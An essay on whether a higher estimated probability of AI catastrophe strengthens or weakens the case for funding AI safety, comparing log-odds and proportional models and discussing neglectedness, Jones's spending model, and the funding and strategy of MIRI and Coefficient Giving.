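Some critics call AI safety a **Pascal's mugging**, a case where a tiny chance of an enormous benefit seems to oblige someone to hand over money. Defenders often reply that the probability of catastrophe isn't tiny.

A story in a 2026 forum post shows why this reply fails. God will flip a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell, and a stranger in an alley offers to fix the result in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but you still shouldn't pay, because the decision depends on how likely your money is to change the outcome, and the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin.

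Under the log-odds model, a higher p(doom) can weaken the case for giving, as the table above shows. The story's writer thought that an individual's chance of averting catastrophe was high enough, partly because the outcome was still so uncertain and partly because most people are only a few acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. Someone nearly certain of catastrophe can use only the second reason.

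In the story, the stranger either helps or does nothing. One reader objected that safety work can also cause catastrophe, and that people in the field believe some respected projects are contributing to one but disagree about which. A commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* thought the whole difficulty was getting the direction right. They argued that even worthless research does harm because it takes up attention, and that exaggerated claims of progress encourage false hope.

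Some people think early warnings about AI risk encouraged the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI and so sped up AI development. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post for Coefficient, said Coefficient's past grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight.

If a grant has a 60% chance of lowering the log-odds of catastrophe as intended and a 40% chance of raising them by the same amount, its expected effect is a fifth of what was intended. Moving from a 50% risk to a 95% risk shrinks a grant's effect on the probability of catastrophe by about the same factor. A funder who has spent months refining a p(doom) but hasn't asked how a project could backfire has probably focused on the wrong estimate.

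### Neglect

An extra dollar usually achieves more when people have spent less already. Suppose the log-odds of catastrophe fall by *k* times the natural logarithm of total useful spending, *X*. With *k* = 1, each doubling of *X* halves the odds.

1. One more dollar raises the logarithm of *X* by about 1/*X*.
2. The log-odds therefore fall by *k*/*X*.
3. Multiplying by the slope of the logistic curve gives

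fall in probability per dollar ≈ *k* × *p*(1 − *p*) / *X*

With *k* = 1 and $100 million of past spending, another $1 million lowers a 50% risk by 0.25 percentage points and a 99% risk by 0.01 points. If past spending on the 99% risk was only $4 million, the extra $1 million lowers that risk by about 0.25 points too, so being 25 times as neglected can offset the whole difference between 50% and 99%.

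This doesn't immediately help a pessimist, because past spending is the same for optimists and pessimists. They may disagree, though, about how much of it was useful. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) described alignment researchers as mostly working on topics "orthogonal to the core difficulties". A funder who thinks only 4% of past spending was useful should divide by only a twenty-fifth of that spending. A dollar spent on useful work then does as much for a funder who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99% as for one who puts it at 50% and thinks all past spending was useful. But if the pessimist can't pick useful projects any better than earlier funders did, only four cents of each new dollar will be useful, and the advantage disappears.

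AI safety is becoming less neglected. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. The *AI safety funder bulletin* projects that Longview Philanthropy's giving will grow from $60 million in 2025 to $350 million in 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation's from nothing to $250 million.

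Pessimists have less reason than others to worry about this crowding. Suppose total useful spending triples and *k* is 1. Someone who began at a 50% risk is now at 25%, and the next dollar reduces risk by only a quarter as much as before. Someone who began at 99% is now at 97.1%, and the next dollar reduces risk by 96% as much as before, because the steeper curve almost offsets the larger *X*.

People who estimate the value of careers in AI safety have debated the same question. One forum table gave alignment researchers a 10% chance of averting disaster in the scenarios where their work mattered, then divided that chance by the number of researchers. A commenter objected that this gives the average researcher's effect, while a newcomer adds less. 500 researchers would presumably have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would. The commenter proposed counting doublings of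 total quality-adjusted effort and suggested that each might cut the risk by 5–10%. Another participant doubted that anyone could write a realistic formula, since success may depend on a particular combination of talented people.

The proportional model assumes that each doubling cuts the risk by a fixed percentage, which implies a very large change in log-odds when the risk is high. A 7% relative cut, the figure used in one careers calculator, lowers the log-odds by 0.12 bits if the risk starts at 10%, but by 3.1 bits if it starts at 99%.

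*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* fixes the total benefit of safety work in advance, rather than treating it as a percentage of the remaining risk. It assumes that expanding the workforce to an ideal 100,000 people would lower the risk by a total of 20 percentage points, and calculates that one more career averts 49 microdooms, or 49 one-in-a-million chances of catastrophe. If about 350 people already work in the field, that figure requires each doubling of the workforce to lower the log-odds of catastrophe by 0.07 bits when the risk is 50%, and by 1.7 bits when it is 99%. Someone who puts the risk at 99% and uses the 49-microdoom figure is therefore assuming that safety researchers are 25 times as effective, measured in log-odds, as someone who puts it at 50% needs to assume.

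### What a whole society should spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates how much a society should spend in total to reduce a single danger of extinction that arrives in about ten years. At the best level of spending, the ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three numbers: how strongly the risk responds to spending, the risk itself, and the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Jones's cautious first guesses are 0.01, 1% and 180, which give safety spending of 1.8% of consumption.

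For more exact results, Jones uses a formula for the risk that remains after spending *x* per person:

remaining risk = *δ*₀ × [(1 − *φ*) + *φe*^(−*αNx*)]

Here *δ*₀ is the baseline risk, *φ* is the share of it that money can remove, *N* is the number of people and *α* measures how effective spending is. In the main case, half the risk is removable, and spending a full year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of the removable risk. The baseline risk multiplies everything in the brackets, so this is the proportional model, in which a given amount of spending removes the same fraction of any risk.

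In Jones's model, the best level of safety spending rises with the risk. Even with no value placed on future generations, it is 8.3% of GDP a year at a baseline risk of 0.5%, 15.8% at 1% and 23.2% at 2%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, and the average best level was 8.1% of GDP for risks of up to 2% and 20.7% for risks of up to 10%.

At such low risks, the proportional and log-odds models give nearly the same results. The next table extends the calculation to much higher risks, with the other assumptions of Jones's main case unchanged. In the log-odds version, the expression in brackets multiplies the odds of catastrophe instead of the risk.

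| Baseline risk | Best spending, Jones's formula | Best spending, log-odds version | Value of the first dollar, log-odds version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP | 15.8% of GDP | $4.20 |
| 50% | 55% | 53% | $106 |
| 90% | 60% | 49% | $38 |
| 99% | 60% | 27% | $4.20 |
| 99.9% | 60% | 0% | $0.42 |

The largest shares are not realistic budgets, and Jones never applied the formula to risks like these. The important result is the difference between the columns. A government that believed the risk was 90% would spend roughly half of GDP under either version. At 99.9%, it would spend 60% under one version and nothing under the other, where the first dollar would buy only 42 cents' worth of safety. Jones likewise finds that spending nothing is best when the risk is only 0.1%.

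Jones thinks people can support much more spending without being pessimists. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that a 1% risk was enough to justify large measures, and that the right amount was at least 1% of American GDP, or over $310 billion a year. Coefficient's $1 billion is about 0.3% of that. *The Economics of p(doom)* also describes current spending as close to zero percent of the world economy.

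The last column of the table is the relevant one for a private donor, who can't choose total spending. Actual spending is so far below any of these targets that the next dollar is worth nearly as much as the first. On these assumptions, that dollar is worth spending if the risk of catastrophe is 99%, but not if it is 99.9%.

### Giving up on a hopeless project

In MIRI's 2017 dialogue, Coral, a security professional, uses Amber's drone project to show why people sometimes have to "triage" their efforts. If the odds of failure are 1,000,000 to 1, tactful advice might make success five times as likely and bring the odds to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success still rounds to 0.0%. Coral would feel differently about a project with a 15% chance of success, where it could make sense to look for ways to raise that chance to 30% or 80%.

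Dividing the odds of failure by five would raise the second project's chance of success from 15% to 47%, a gain of 32 percentage points. Amber's project would gain 0.0004 points from the same improvement, about 80,000 times less. An adviser with time for only one project should help the second.

This advice works because the adviser has another project to help. Coral tells Amber that if people need secure drones, somebody else will have to build them. A funder can similarly drop a weak line of alignment research for a stronger one. But if one careless AI developer is enough to cause catastrophe, giving up on that developer does not reduce the danger. Coral admits that the drones pose the same problem, and suspects that Amber is "screwed" as long as success depends on someone like the man in charge. Whether to give up on the whole problem is a separate decision that depends on what else the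 funder could do with the money.

### Changing the kind of work

MIRI kept working on the problem but changed its approach. It had begun a new programme of alignment research in 2017, which Soares wrote by the end of 2020 had "largely failed". In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI judged it very unlikely that alignment researchers would make progress quickly enough, and prioritised policy and communication over research. It now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. If governments weren't ready for that, MIRI wanted them to at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop development later.

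MIRI thought policy efforts were "very unlikely to save us", but considered every other plan it knew of even less likely to succeed.

A funder choosing between alignment research and a campaign for a treaty needs to know which one shifts the log-odds more per dollar, and can't learn that from p(doom). One forum writer with a p(doom) of about 50% also chose to campaign for a pause in AI development, for much the same reason as MIRI, which was that the other plans looked worse.

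MIRI shifted toward campaigning because it was disappointed with its research and because, after the release of ChatGPT, policymakers and the public took its warnings more seriously than it had expected. MIRI thought research would have more time to succeed if governments slowed AI down, so a successful campaign would also make research more valuable.

MIRI's Lisa Thiergart disagreed in a footnote to the update. She argued that MIRI was better suited to research in the medium to long term, and expected more from persuading AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from regulation in the next one to three years. A commenter pointed out that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the central problem, and that many shared the same assumptions. Physicists once spent decades searching for the ether, which doesn't exist, before Einstein found a better theory.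 On this view, slow progress so far is weak evidence of how much a fresh approach could achieve.

Events since then give MIRI's choice some support. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that p(doom) had suddenly become a question for lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people, after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic drew wide attention. MIRI has since noted that AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees have called for a possible slowdown. Public opinion could evidently shift, as MIRI had hoped, but it is hard to tell how much of the shift MIRI caused or how much the shift has lowered the risk.

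### One large programme, or leaving the field

When the risk is well above 50%, each halving of the odds removes more risk than the last. This gives a pessimistic funder a reason to prefer one very large programme to scattered small grants. MIRI's update mentions the possibility of a "megaproject" to end the period of greatest danger.

Some funders can now pay for big projects by themselves. Coefficient says most of its global catastrophic risk grants above $20 million date from 2026. They include its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. To explain these large grants, Coefficient cites its confidence in the teams and how soon powerful AI may arrive, but not increasing returns.

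Small donors can't pay for a whole programme, but they can make their gifts conditional on other people's. The Survival and Flourishing Fund promised MIRI $1.6 million in 2025 on condition that other donors matched it, and they did. Such a condition protects a donor from funding a first step that nobody follows up. But moving a 99% risk towards the middle of the curve would take far more than a few million dollars.

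A donor can also stop funding AI safety, but a 99% risk of catastrophe isn't a sufficient reason to do so, as the first table shows. The case for stopping is stronger if the best available project has a very small effect, or if the donor can't tell whether it helps or harms. Saving the money for later is less attractive if the danger is near. Coefficient argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more to them than money in two years.

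### How funders have used risk estimates

The Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was unusually explicit in linking its grants to a risk estimate. In 2022, Beckstead, who then worked there, announced prizes for anyone who could change the fund's estimates about AI. One estimate was a 15% chance that, if someone developed artificial general intelligence by 2070, people would lose control of it and go extinct or lose most of their future potential. The fund offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved this estimate down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%.

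The table shows how much each change would affect the value of a small project, compared with its value at 15%.

| New estimate | Prize | Log-odds model | Proportional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $1.5 million | 0.23 times | 0.2 times |
| 7% | $500,000 | 0.51 times | 0.47 times |
| 35% | $500,000 | 1.8 times | 2.3 times |
| 75% | $1.5 million | 1.5 times | 5 times |

Under the log-odds model, a small project is worth slightly less when the probability of catastrophe is 75% than when it is 35%, yet the fund offered three times as much for a change to 75%. It may have been using something like the proportional model. More likely, it expected a very high estimate to change which projects it supported as well as how much it gave. Beckstead wrote that the fund might be focusing on entirely the wrong aspects of AI, and that large changes in probability would have clearer consequences for its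 work.

FTX went bankrupt before the contest closed, and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead then thought it very unlikely that anyone would receive a prize, so the contest can't show how a new estimate would have changed the grants.

A survey from February 2026 suggests that people in the field disagree about where money should go for reasons other than their p(doom). Before a summit on existential risk, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, with a range from 5% to 95%. Half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and under the log-odds model, a small project is worth only about twice as much at 50% as at 14%.

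Respondents slightly favoured spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, and strongly favoured spending more on preventing people from using AI to seize power. Those who expected artificial general intelligence by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a misaligned AI takeover, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. When asked which fields most needed significantly more resources, respondents favoured advocacy and policy, and only 15% chose technical safety research. So people far less pessimistic than MIRI commonly share its preference for policy over research. But one commenter pointed out that the organisers had invited people who largely shared an outlook, and that some widely read papers circulated for the event had argued that human takeovers were a risk.

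Coefficient Giving has also argued publicly for giving more without relying on a particular p(doom). In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it argued that the field is neglected, calling efforts to reduce the risks "profoundly underfunded". In 2026, it gave two main reasons for speeding up. Powerful AI may arrive within a few years, and a wave of new donations may follow, so organisations should prepare to use them well.

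By 2026, Coefficient was also short of grantmakers. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, it expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and warned that with one fewer hire, that money would usually go unspent for another year. A commenter asked why five established organisations could then still each use another $10 million. The reply was that some wanted other funders so they could stay independent, some would use the extra money well but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard, and others were waiting for staff to reassess them. An independent donor who already knows a good organisation may therefore achieve more by giving to it directly than by adding to a large fund. The *X* in the neglect formula should count whatever is scarce, which may be skilled people more than dollars.

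### Does near-certainty weaken an application?

If a funder accepts the log-odds model and uses each applicant's own p(doom), a project from an applicant who says catastrophe is 99% likely will seem likely to achieve little. An identical project from an applicant who says 50% will look about 25 times as good. A funder who used the proportional model instead would favor the applicant who said 99%. Either method gives applicants a reason to misstate their estimates.

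Funders can apply their own baseline probability of catastrophe to every application, and ask applicants only how far the project would shift the log-odds and why. An applicant's reasons for pessimism may still be useful, for example if they show that a popular technique will fail. The funder can then use those reasons to revise either the estimated shift or the baseline for every project.

MIRI's fundraising is the best available evidence of how donors treat near-certainty. Its leaders wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in its fundraising appeal MIRI called the default outcome of superintelligence "lethal" but the situation "not hopeless". According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), the appeal raised $3.4 million, including the matching grant. That was 57% of the $6 million target, but more than any earlier MIRI fundraiser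 had raised. About 195 of the roughly 350 donors were new. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Together the gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

So an organisation that thinks catastrophe is nearly certain can still raise money. We can't tell from the figures whether MIRI would have raised more with a lower estimate. It had a bestselling book that year and hadn't held a fundraiser since 2019, while a fall in cryptocurrency prices may have reduced gifts from some of its usual supporters. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, is to receive over $70 million from Coefficient over two years, but it does different work, and MIRI's whole 2026 budget was only about $8 million.

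In a forum discussion of the appeal, potential donors mostly questioned MIRI's record. One asked which past projects had succeeded, how MIRI could tell, and what they had cost. Another doubted that Yudkowsky understood modern AI well enough to justify such confidence. A MIRI employee replied that donors who want to buy a specific, measurable result should probably give less to MIRI, because it tries many unusual things that may each have only a small chance of working. None of these potential donors objected that a 99% risk leaves too little for a donation to achieve.

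Near-certainty may damage an applicant's credibility more. In 2024, a critic who put the risk below 20% complained that MIRI based its confidence on informal arguments and made too few predictions that anyone could test before the catastrophe. Another commenter worried that if alignment research seemed to go well for a few years, MIRI would lose so much credibility that people would stop listening to its other warnings.

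MIRI (2024) wrote in its communications strategy that several people had advised it to be more diplomatic and less bold. It refused, partly because it thought only the full message would persuade governments to act. It also said that many people at other organisations agreed with it in private but told the public a weaker version. If that is true, some people's public estimates of p(doom) are lower than their private ones, and a funder who judges applicants by their public estimates will tend to favour the less candid ones. No funder appears to have published data on whether applicants with higher estimates receive less money.
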